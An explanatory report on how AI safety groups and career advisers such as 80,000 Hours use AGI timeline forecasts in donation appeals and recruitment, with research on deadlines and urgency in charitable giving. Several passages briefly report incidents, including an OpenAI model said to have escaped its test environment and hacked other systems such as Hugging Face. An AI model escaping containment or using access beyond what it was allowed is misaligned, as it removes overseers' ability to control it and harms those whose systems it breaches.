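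A commenter replied that most people, including many who may make the most important decisions, don't believe that very powerful AI is coming within the decade. The commenter thought that careful forecasts had already drawn governments' attention to the risks, and noted that timeline models sometimes give later dates than people at AI companies and Bay Area parties do. Elmore had allowed that a good forecast could help with outreach, but she answered that timelines cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Both relied on their impressions of what persuades people.

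In 2026, another supporter of a pause argued almost the opposite. Because the whole world is at stake, this writer said, campaigners should ignore the median forecast and aim for a treaty by the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. The writer put that year at 2026, using the low end of a published combination of forecasts, called the situation an emergency, and suggested in the comments that worried readers could donate to PauseAI.

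The writer is open about the selective emphasis, stating the probability and explaining why the early date should take priority, so readers can judge the reasoning. One critic objected to the milestone. A forecasting question behind the 10% figure counts a system as "weak" AGI if it can pass a Turing test (a test of whether it can pass for a human in conversation), a set of language puzzles and a school exam, and can also play an old video game. The critic saw no reason why such a system should be dangerous. The writer replied that a single system must do all four, which implies broad ability. The critic answered that somebody could train one network on just those four tasks, and the writer conceded this but noted that nobody seemed to have done it. The 10% figure is not a forecast about dangerous AI, so it can't establish that there is an emergency.

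### Does the date change with the audience?

PauseAI uses the same forecasting question in *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, an explanatory page that seems to date from about 2024. It writes that the predicted date for weak AGI fell from 2057 to 2026 in three years, and concludes that weak AGI is already here. It also cites Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024 and urges readers to act on "the small chance that we could be months away".

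PauseAI's donation pages explain how the group spends money and list its achievements, but don't say how soon superintelligence might arrive. The warning that it could be months away appears elsewhere on the group's website. If PauseAI were claiming earlier dates to attract donations, one would expect those dates on the donation pages and more cautious claims elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a visitor who has just read the warning on the same website doesn't need to see it again when donating.

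MIRI's forecast appears to be the same in its messages to donors as in its other writing. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it very unlikely that research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI was increasingly pessimistic about solving the problem "in time". The December 2024 message to donors was equally bleak and also gave no date. The online companion to the 2025 book deliberately gives no date either. The December 2025 donation appeal adds the remark about the next few years, but it is too hedged to count as a different forecast.

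Lightcone Infrastructure gave a nearer time horizon to its better-informed audience. On its standing donation page, it calls this century critical for humanity and says that people might not survive it. In its long appeal to readers of its own forum, who mostly know the debate already, it says it expects AI to be a big deal "probably reasonably soon". The standing page may be older, which could explain the difference.

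PauseAI US's donation pages are loosely consistent with Elmore's advice to fellow campaigners, which is to talk less about timelines because they scare newcomers. The pages don't mention any timelines, but they do use the phrase "before it's too late" in appeals to strangers. She could fairly answer that warning that time is short is different from naming a year.

ControlAI's texts are harder to compare. Its public campaign page, *Extinction from AI*, quotes the heads of AI companies on superintelligence and the risk of extinction, while ControlAI gives potential funders a timetable for a ban. Readers would need ControlAI's own forecast for superintelligence to tell whether that timetable reflects when it expects the danger or only how long it thinks lobbying takes.

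By late 2026, AI safety groups were using recent events in place of some forecasts to convey urgency. Readers can check an incident at once, but they have to wait to see whether a forecast was right. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called its August 2026 newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet" and led with a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI. MIRI's updates that autumn referred to a series of rogue AI incidents and to calls from company heads for a slowdown. These are newsletters and commentary rather than donation appeals.

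These comparisons can't establish anyone's motive. Consistent texts could come from a group that sincerely believes its forecast, whether or not motivated reasoning produced that belief, or from a group that is careful to keep its story straight. A mismatch between fundraising and research texts would also be ambiguous, since a fundraiser has a few hundred words and a researcher may have fifty pages. Better evidence would be an internal record, which public web pages don't contain, showing that a group moved an early date to the top of a letter because doing so had raised more money in a trial.

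### What an adviser tells donors

Donors can also consult people who aren't raising money for a particular group. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) draws on two rounds of evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has a sense of urgency, since he focuses mainly on work that might stop AI from killing everyone, but his general advice is about judgement and incentives and sets no deadline for donating. He tells donors to rely on their own judgement of what works and to refuse to fund any group whose methods they think are ineffective or harmful, whatever his own opinion of the group.

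He particularly emphasises local knowledge. Large funders have probably already paid for the best opportunities that are easy to recognise, so a small donor who picks from what remains may be choosing among projects that better-informed people turned down. A donor who personally knows of good work that others haven't noticed avoids this problem. This is a reason to be wary of public appeals, however urgent they sound.

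Mowshowitz also warns against giving only to groups that would otherwise collapse. If donors do that, organisations learn to put their most valuable work at risk, while those that live within their means or protect their core projects get less. He suggests rewarding people for what they have already achieved, and giving some of them money without conditions so they don't have to keep worrying about the next application.

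His warning applies awkwardly to Lightcone, which told donors that it might close. Mowshowitz had named it as his top choice, while disclosing his own ties to it. The risk of closure seems to have been real. Lightcone says that several institutions had stopped or reduced their funding for political or institutional reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. A donor would have to look at several years of accounts to tell that situation from one where a group has let its reserves run down because emergencies raise money.

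Another kind of time pressure comes from a possible influx of donations. Mowshowitz expects that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be able to sell their shares and donate large sums. Lightcone guessed that Anthropic had about a 35% chance of going public in 2026, and that its employees might then be trying to give away billions of dollars a year. One reader of Lightcone's appeal thought it would be sad to let the group die just before this money arrived, but wanted to know how likely it was to arrive. If it is likely, a small donation now could keep a useful group alive until richer donors take over, even if AGI is decades away.

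## How do short timelines enter career advice and recruitment?

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, one of the field's main career advisers, announced that it would concentrate on AGI. One of its main reasons was the year by which AGI might arrive, which appeals for donations rarely name. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people find careers in which they can do the most good. It is closely tied to effective altruism, and 59% of respondents to a 2024 survey of that movement said it had been important in getting them involved.

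### Why 80,000 Hours turned to AGI

80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AGI by 2030 was plausible, though "far from guaranteed". They said this was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They argued that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was mainly in how much effort it devoted to AI.

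They supported the date with a Metaculus forecast, research by Epoch AI on what might limit the growth of AI systems, a review of the arguments by Convergence Analysis, and the opinions of AI company insiders. Jessica Taylor would presumably have objected to relying on the insiders, who gain if people believe that AGI is near. A commenter, David Mathers, objected to the forecast's definition of AGI, which a system meets by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, imitating a human and assembling a complicated model car. He pointed out that none of these tasks takes days or weeks, and that none tests whether a system can learn new work as fast as a person.

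Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy. He explained that 80,000 Hours mainly used a definition by DeepMind researchers, under which AGI performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The internal strategy document had footnotes about this, but the team cut them from the public post for brevity. Because recruitment texts are short, caveats are probably often lost this way, without any intent to mislead. A day later, his colleague Cody Fenwick used the same Metaculus forecast to answer a commenter who had cited a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and skilled forecasters expected it in 2060. Fenwick mentioned the forecast's problems, but replied that its date had since moved from about 2057 to 2030.

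### What changed, and what came of it

Bowerman listed the planned changes in April 2025.

| Service | Plan |
|---|---|
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years |
| New articles | None on subjects unrelated to AI safety |
| Advice calls | Much the same people as before, with a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | More automated listing of jobs in global health, climate and animal welfare, to free staff time for AI |
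| Headhunting | Still focused on AI |

80,000 Hours had already changed its approach to headhunting, in which staff send employers lists of promising candidates, partly because of timelines. It stopped headhunting in January 2021, when early data suggested that advice calls were more cost-effective, and restarted in 2023. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that by then it knew more candidates, there were more jobs to fill, and it thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which favoured programmes with quick results. This seems a sensible use of a forecast, because filling a vacancy can help within months, while interesting a first-year student in AI safety may take many years to produce results.

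By the time of the review, staff had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which a search made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. More may emerge, since hiring takes time and many of the searches were recent. Automation had cut the staff time per search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes, and the main limit was now the number of worthwhile jobs to fill.

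Applications for advice calls grew from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, while the number of calls rose from 284 to 1,317. That is a drop from roughly one call for every three applications to one for every seven. The growth in demand may not be due to short timelines, since all of it came before the March 2025 announcement, and 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship between 2023 and mid-2025.

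The organisation's new video programme had clearer success with a short timeline. Its first long video, about *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. The year in the title may have helped, but so may the story and the presenter.

80,000 Hours warned that brevity had made the review "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", because problems are harder to write about clearly. It also said it wasn't fundraising, which counts a little against the idea that the new urgency was a pitch to donors, although a charity always has existing funders to satisfy. Its more obvious interest is in recruits, since it exists to get people to change careers.

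### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

In August 2026, the website version of 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* read "within the next decade", while the forum post, addressed to people who mostly knew the debate, still read "by 2030". A reader comparing the two could easily conclude that 80,000 Hours had given insiders one date and the public another.

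A December 2025 copy of the same 80,000 Hours page also has "by 2030", so the two audiences read the same date for most of a year. In a footnote to the newer version, 80,000 Hours explains that the page used the 2030 date through January 2026. It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely, and it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

The footnote is much more useful than the sentence it qualifies, but it still fits very different forecasts. One forecaster might give 15% to AGI by 2030, 20% to the following five years and 65% to later or never, while another might give 45%, 48% and 7%. Both could honestly call AGI within a decade plausible, but they would probably give a 20-year-old different advice.

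The edit made the page less urgent, and 80,000 Hours disclosed it. Nobody can infer a motive from the edit alone. The organisation kept the same strategy, which is defensible because AGI in 2033 would still come early in the career of anyone graduating now, but this suggests that its decision never depended much on 2030 in particular. An individual's decision might depend more on the exact date. A student who began a five-year PhD in 2025 would finish around 2030, after AGI if it arrived in 2029 but before it if it arrived in 2033, and that difference could change whether the student should start the PhD.

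Expert opinion also shifted back and forth within about a year and a half, less time than most people need for a doctorate. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, podcast host Robert Wiblin recalled the confident claims of early 2025, when the head of OpenAI said his company knew how to build AGI and the head of DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said he had recorded a video on why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but by the time he published it, the mood was swinging back towards early dates.

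### Adviser or recruiter?

The most popular comment on 80,000 Hours and Bowerman's post came from a reader, Rockwell, who found the new direction valuable but mourned the old organisation. It had spent 13 years building trust as an adviser on many causes, and Rockwell thought smaller groups couldn't replace it soon. Like several others, Rockwell wanted the AI work to have a separate name. Fenwick answered that staff had considered a second website, but the existing one did not reflect the urgency they thought AI deserved. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, added that a new organisation would take a lot of time and work, and that the shift was urgent. The forecast was therefore also a reason to reject the slower option the critics preferred.

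Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a student group at the University of Chicago, said the group asked members of its introductory course to sign up for career advice from 80,000 Hours. The organisers already felt uncomfortable presenting this as advice on all kinds of careers, and he expected them to stop. Neel Nanda replied that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, it was far better to be open about them.

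Another commenter, Jason, thought openness settled only part of the matter. He described career advice as ranging from client-centred counselling to recruiting for a cause. In his view, 80,000 Hours had never been purely a counsellor, but it was moving further towards recruiting. This affects how people treat a forecast date. Readers expect a donation appeal to argue for its own side, but someone who asks for career advice may assume that the adviser has already weighed the forecast with their interests in mind.

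Koehler made the most direct statement about urgency as a recruiting tool. She hoped the shift would attract new audiences, such as older people "who are more motivated by urgency", but said it might well shrink the audience overall. She thought this was worth it because 80,000 Hours would be telling people what it really believed, and because careers differ so much in how much good they do. Her willingness to accept a smaller audience suggests that 80,000 Hours did not choose its message only for its reach. But a smaller audience could still help recruitment if the people who remained were more likely to work on AI, so it is unclear from her comment whether urgency was a reason for the shift or a welcome side effect.

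She also said that staff planned to find framings that resonated by running A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors. If any of those tests compared dates, the results could reveal selective emphasis that isn't visible on public web pages.

Two readers' accounts suggest that an urgent message about AI could lose some recruits. Romain Barbe discovered effective altruism while looking for career advice, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a website about AI. He later translated the 80,000 Hours career guide into French, and the largest share of his donations in the year before he wrote went to AI. A young reader posting as BiologyTranslated credited the organisation's coaching with their move from clinical medicine to biosecurity and pandemics. In the comments on *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (2025), this reader guessed that a similar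 newcomer today would feel pushed into AI before they were ready and would probably give up. Two accounts can't show how common this is, but Barbe's suggests that a broad, unhurried introduction can sometimes produce more support for AI safety than an urgent one, if it has enough time to work.

BiologyTranslated's main complaint was that 80,000 Hours had neither warned nor consulted anyone. Notice would have let other advisers prepare to fill the gap and given student groups time to find new material for their courses. One commenter asked in reply what three months' warning would have achieved, and argued that an independent organisation should do what it thinks best. Another said that the announcement only made official what had long been true. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, said on the original thread that the organisation had been discussing the change for more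 than a year. Her account answers the suspicion that the decision was rushed, but it makes the lack of warning harder to excuse, since 80,000 Hours would have had time to tell the student groups.

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI progress levelled off. Koehler accepted that it might suffer, and said staff planned to tell people that a career plan relying on fast progress was a bet they might lose. She said slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having expressed an uncertain view. One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its old focus if its timelines proved wrong. Another, JWS, suggested that the podcast interview more people who doubted that AGI was near, and warned that the shift could look to outsiders like "surprising and suspicious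 convergence". Interviewing more sceptics seems the easiest of the remedies offered, and it would let listeners deciding on a career hear the case against the forecast from people who find that case convincing.

### What recruits say

Much of this advice leads people to training programmes and fellowships. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 lists MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, among the placements its staff are most excited about. *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* says that BlueDot had also moved away from biosecurity and towards AI. BlueDot's November 2026 course for founders gives applicants little notice, which is awkward for anyone who needs time off work, but the course is short enough that anyone who regrets taking it will have lost little.

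In the autumn of 2026, Marketplace, an American radio programme, met Matthew Khoriaty at a picnic in San Francisco. He had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year to take a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, for a third of the pay. He said the world was at risk and he wanted to reduce that risk. Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher at a software company who studies how AI agents work together, was questioning her plans for a PhD. Elliot Callender had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI and intended to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

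Marketplace found a sense of urgency in all three people it spoke to, but none of them gave a year in the published remarks. Khoriaty talked about danger. Gunasekaran said there were plenty of reasons for concern without discussing the end of the world, and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI. All three had chosen to spend a Sunday afternoon discussing calls to slow AI down, so they can't be taken to represent everyone who changes career. To find out how much dates matter, a survey would need to ask career changers when they expected AGI and what they would have done if they had expected it ten years later. The 2024 survey that 80,000 Hours cites deals instead with which organisations influenced people.

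Callender's sense of urgency also affected his life outside work. He told Marketplace that he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. If every second of life has equal value and being hit means death, that trade breaks even for someone with a billion seconds left to live, or about 32 years. He is therefore right that his remaining time matters, but his estimate of the risk is doubtful, because the chance is surely higher for anyone who habitually steps in front of traffic. If AGI arrives late or goes well, he will have taken those risks for nothing.

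Another commenter on 80,000 Hours and Bowerman's post asked how the organisation handled the effect of such ideas on young people's mental health. The commenter had decided against AI safety work partly because it would "totally fry my nerves". Koehler replied that 80,000 Hours had no official guidance on this issue, and that the issue was one reason not to recommend the work to everybody.

### Who pays if the date is wrong?

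Donors who act on a forecast for 2029 know in advance how much money they could lose, can divide it among several charities and can stop giving the following year. Most recruits have to choose one full-time job or course at a time, and they may not learn whether the forecast was right until the option they turned down is no longer available.

The size of the loss depends on what they gave up. Khoriaty is forgoing about $130,000 for each full year on the lower salary, but he got an offer from Amazon and may well be able to get another. Gunasekaran already has a job in AI, and if she postpones a PhD she can still apply later. A student who drops out of a first degree is in a worse position, because they may lose their funding and their place, and employers may prefer applicants who finished for years afterwards. They would gain experience in AI safety, which could be valuable if the field keeps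 growing, but they would be relying on employers in one industry to value it.

Waiting is risky too, because someone who is still in graduate school when AGI arrives will have missed the chance to influence it. But the two mistakes affect advisers and recruits differently. For an adviser, a few great successes can make up for many unsuccessful careers, but they don't help the people who had those careers. 80,000 Hours defends its strategy as a bet that is right "in expectation", meaning on average across the possible outcomes, which is a reasonable standard for an organisation that advises more than a thousand people a year.

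Urgent recruitment can also attract more people than the field has jobs for. 80,000 Hours reported a shortage of suitable roles for its headhunters to fill. It also surveyed 91 employers about its job board and found that the number of weaker applicants had grown. Extra applicants take an employer some time to assess but give it a better choice of candidates. An applicant who has already quit another job to apply gives up much more, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 doesn't show how likely they are to be hired.

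Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has tied career decisions closely to AI timelines. In April 2025 he published an essay called "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?", with a subtitle about what AI systems could do in five years. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi about his new book, he described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior government official may have great influence now, while a new graduate may have more to gain from building skills. This is better advice for a recruit than a single forecast date because it considers what the person could do in each scenario.

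Funders can also take on some of the risk. BlueDot's grants for career changers, for instance, move part of the cost from the recruit to the donor, who can spread it across many recruits. Even if a grant replaces lost salary for a while, a recruit who abandoned a degree is still without it.

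## Do deadlines and urgency make people give or volunteer more?

Researchers have tested response deadlines on tens of thousands of potential donors and found little sign that shorter ones produce more gifts. There is much less evidence about the effect of giving a nearer date for a threat, but in one American experiment on AI forecasts, nearer dates did not generally worry people more than distant ones. This evidence bears on critics' accusation that AI safety groups shorten their timelines for money, which assumes that urgency brings money in.

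### Now or never

Damgaard and Gravert (2017), in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, tested deadlines on about 53,000 previous donors to DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity. Each person received either an email promising that an anonymous donor would add 10 kroner (about $2) to any gift that arrived by the deadline, or a text message promising 5 kroner. Damgaard and Gravert randomly assigned deadlines ranging from midnight the next day to about a month away. They ran the campaign in late spring so that Christmas and the end of the tax year wouldn't interfere.

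The length of the deadline made no detectable difference to whether people gave. Damgaard and Gravert's 2014 working paper of the same title has the detailed figures. Among people who received a text, 3.9% gave under each of the two short deadlines and 3.5% gave when they had a month. Most donors gave almost as soon as the message arrived, whichever deadline they had. In the text group with a month to respond, only 11% of the donations came after the first three days, and none came in the last two weeks.

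A short deadline could still modestly increase giving. The working paper's counts for the text messages give a 95% confidence interval from about 7% fewer donors to about 32% more. The email results are even less precise, because only nine people in the group with the longest deadline gave. Everyone also had some deadline and some matching money, so the experiment can't show how a deadline compares with none.

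Almost a third of the individual donations to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser arrived on the last day. The end of the American tax year seems a likelier cause than the fundraiser's matching deadline, because people with the longest deadlines for the Danish matching offer didn't rush to give before it expired on 1 July (emails) or 22 July (texts). Reminders could also explain MIRI's late surge.

Damgaard's business school, Aarhus BSS, announced the findings in a press release, *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, in which Damgaard suggested that people under pressure agree to give quickly but give less. There is little evidence for this. Text donors could only give a fixed 25 kroner, so the claim depends on the email donors, and apparently on the nine people who gave under the longest deadline. According to Damgaard and Gravert's working paper, those nine gave an average of 417 kroner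 each, compared with 169 for donors with three days and 182 for those with ten. Two or three generous people could account for that gap.

The figures for the nine donors are also inconsistent. In the same table, their combined gifts total 1,650 kroner, which would make the average 183 kroner and eliminate the effect. The lower figure fits the campaign's overall total, but the higher one fits the paper's regression. This evidence is too weak to justify lengthening a charity's deadlines in the hope of larger gifts.

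### What pressure does to a mailing list

In Denmark, short deadlines in text messages clearly led more people to unsubscribe: about 3% did so, compared with 1.5% of those given a month. For every thousand people texted, about 16 more unsubscribed with a short deadline than with a month, and perhaps four more donated, though the difference in donations may be due to chance. Among email recipients, the length of the deadline made no significant difference to unsubscribing.

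Reminders worked better than deadlines but had a similar drawback, in that more people unsubscribed. Some of the people with a ten-day deadline received a second email three days before it expired. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) compared about 8,700 people who received this reminder with a similar number who didn't. In the reminder group, 46 people gave and 318 unsubscribed, compared with 30 and 186 in the other group. The evidence that reminders increased giving is borderline (p = 0.066), but the extra unsubscribes were far too many to be chance.

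Damgaard and Gravert then estimated that, after allowing for what the lost subscribers would have given later, a reminder was worth only about 1 krone ($0.18) per recipient to the charity. They valued the annoyance to each recipient at $2.35, though this estimate depends heavily on their model of why people unsubscribe. In a second experiment on about 43,000 past donors, they told one group to expect only one email in the next three months. Unsubscriptions fell from 0.49% to 0.30%, and giving didn't change.

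A group's own timelines affect how it should weigh these drawbacks. Appeals that annoy a mailing list bring in money now and lose it later, which is a better trade for a group that thinks only two years are left. A charity that sincerely expects AGI in 2028 has a reason to press its supporters hard, and its emails could look just like those of a charity exploiting a date it doesn't believe in.

### Why a month can be worse than no deadline

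In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) asked people for time instead of money. They wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders, picked at random from the electoral roll, and invited them to complete a five-minute online survey. For each completed survey, the researchers gave $10 to the participant's choice of World Vision or the Salvation Army. A third of the letters gave people about a week to respond, a third about a month, and a third didn't mention a deadline.

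The table shows their response rates alongside those from Denmark and from an older experiment in which Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire.

| Request | Shortest deadline | Middle deadline | Longest deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish donors, by text | 3.9% (next day) | 3.9% (3 days) | 3.5% (34 days) | – |
| Danish donors, by email | 0.36% (3 days) | 0.34% (10 days) | 0.31% (34 days) | – |
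| New Zealand survey for charity | 6.59% (a week) | – | 5.53% (a month) | 8.32% |
| Students' questionnaire for $5 | 60% (5 days) | – | 42% (3 weeks) | 25% |

The New Zealanders responded most often when they had no deadline and least often when they had a month. The difference between those two groups is the most secure part of the result, because one that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries. The one-week group beat the one-month group by just 11 responses, which could easily be luck. Knowles and colleagues report a significant difference between the week and the month, but their regression bases its margin of error on the three mailings as units, and three is too few for that method to be reliable. They have better evidence that people with a week responded sooner.

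Forgetting is one explanation. In a model by the economist Dmitry Taubinsky, people put off a task they intend to do, and each day they become less likely to think of it. To use invented numbers, if someone has a 10% chance each day of forgetting for good and waits until the last moment, they have a 48% chance of remembering a task due in a week but only a 4% chance of remembering one due in 30 days. People who overestimate their memory will wait too long. Taubinsky assumes that people with no deadline will eventually be reminded of the task, so they still get it done.

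The timing of the responses doesn't fit that last step. If people with no deadline eventually remembered to respond, many of their responses should have come late, but only three arrived after the first month. The no-deadline group produced 30 more responses than the one-month group, and 20 of those 30 came in the first three days, when few people would have had time to forget.

Knowles and colleagues therefore suggest that people also take a deadline as a sign of how much the task matters. Someone asked for help may feel they should respond promptly, but a month's deadline suggests that they can wait. With no deadline, they may still feel they should respond promptly. In an earlier draft, *Deadlines, Procrastination, and Forgetting in Charitable Tasks* (2017), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues presented this as the hypothesis they were testing and claimed support for it. By 2021 they were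 calling it speculation, which is fairer, since they didn't ask anyone how urgent the request seemed.

Tversky and Shafir's students did worst with no deadline, the opposite of the New Zealanders. Knowles and colleagues think the difference may be that the students were earning money for themselves, so they already knew what the task was worth to them and didn't need to infer it from a deadline. The letter lying on a kitchen table may also have reminded the New Zealanders of the task. Either way, the effect of a deadline depends on the task, and an email appeal doesn't leave a physical reminder in the home.

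Knowles and colleagues review an American fundraising experiment by Karlan, List and Shafir in which adding an urgent phrase such as "now is the time to give" didn't increase donations. Extending the deadline for matching funds from the end of October to the end of December made no significant difference either. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Knowles and Servátka also found no difference in giving between deadlines of an hour, a day and a week.

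### Choosing the urgent task over the better one

A response deadline might still change what people choose, even if it doesn't make them more generous. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) studied how people choose between urgent and important tasks. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that, in five experiments, a short time limit could lead people to pick a task even when another one paid better. The effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy.

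People can have good reasons to do urgent tasks first, and the researchers tried to rule these out. According to Government Executive (2018), the short tasks included chores such as writing out captchas backwards. Participants could do each one only once, and finishing it didn't lead to more paid work. Zhu concluded that the time limit itself was attractive.

The urgency in these experiments came from a limit on when people could do the task, so the finding is about response deadlines and doesn't show that people respond to a forecast of danger. People also don't always favour urgent tasks. In a task game in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, players who didn't plan ahead gave too much weight to important tasks, which lowered their scores. The game was too different from Zhu's experiments to count as a failed replication, but it suggests that the bias towards urgent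 tasks depends on the setting.

If the mere urgency effect extends to donations, a deadline could lead donors to give to the charity that set it instead of a better one, without increasing the total they give. The charity with the deadline would see its donations rise but could not tell what donors would otherwise have done with the money. A donor can guard against this by deciding what to support before looking at any deadlines.

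### Does a nearer threat date worry people more?

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, directly tested the effect of giving people different dates for AI's threat to jobs. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth, a control group, got no date. Menon and Zhang used "transformative AI" to mean a system that threatens jobs, which is narrower than the usual definition.

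In Menon and Zhang's experiment, shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were slightly more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they didn't want different policies.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly increased worry. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that finding or with the published abstract. A result can be significant for one group and just miss significance for another when the two groups hardly differ, so the 2060 result doesn't show that distant dates are more frightening.

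The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. Later survey evidence makes this plausible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), and 2037 among the public. Most readers of an appeal that cites 2029 would have to accept that AI is moving much faster than they think before the date could alarm them.

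Menon and Zhang ran their survey in March 2024, and people who have since watched AI improve may find near dates more credible. Losing a job is also a very different threat from human extinction. Most importantly, the survey measured opinions and didn't ask anyone to give up money or time. Its result gives reason to doubt that an early date rouses the general public, but it can't rule out an effect on donations.

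*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested whether people would respond more strongly to climate change if a letter from the future made it feel personal. The 1,654 participants read a letter from a hypothetical person in the future, a letter from a future child, or a factual climate report. Neither letter significantly increased support for climate policy or willingness to donate a cash bonus to a reforestation charity. This is indirect evidence about deadlines, because the letters tried to make a distant threat feel close without changing its date.

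### Fear and recent events

Predictions of when a threat will arrive usually come with a frightening message, which may matter more than the date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results conflict with the idea that predicting extinction is an easy way to win over the public. The researchers, several of whom work for campaigning organisations, use them to argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms.

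Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the response was weak because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think these tendencies limited the effect of *AI 2027*, which attracted press attention but, they argue, felt unrealistic to people with no intuitive grasp of exponential progress. These explanations are plausible, although psychologists disagree about how robust some of the research on reminders of death is. The ranking of themes also doesn't show that the date was the problem, since extinction might do just as badly without one.

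How people respond to a danger probably also depends on whether they think they can do anything about it. Theories of fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, often separate belief in the threat from belief in the remedy. On this view, frightened people will act if they see something useful to do, and will otherwise try not to think about the subject. A near date could therefore discourage donations as well as encourage them, because it makes the danger more pressing but also makes it harder to believe that $50 will change anything in time.

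*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that heard messages about both a danger and its remedies. In two rounds in July and August 2026, liberals and conservatives reacted to a script about AI risk. Participants supported specific policies, such as mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some liberals doubted that companies would comply or that the government could enforce the rules.

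In the first round, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

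Engagious reported a large improvement, but it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Still, if past incidents persuade people better than forecasts, fundraisers have less reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

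Giving after disasters fits the same pattern. Damgaard and Gravert charted several years of donations from DanChurchAid's supporters and found peaks every December, during the 2011 famine in East Africa and after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Chronic hunger has no comparable moment when everyone is thinking about it. But a disaster brings urgent need, news coverage and probably extra appeals all at once, and the chart can't separate their effects. Donors could also see that the earthquake had happened, which isn't true of an AI catastrophe forecast for 2029.

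People already interested in AI risk are a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, hosted by Harvard in March 2026. Afterwards, their median estimate was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and 96% thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They had chosen to attend, so the figures are weak evidence of public opinion, but people who go to such talks are the ones a small research group would want as donors.

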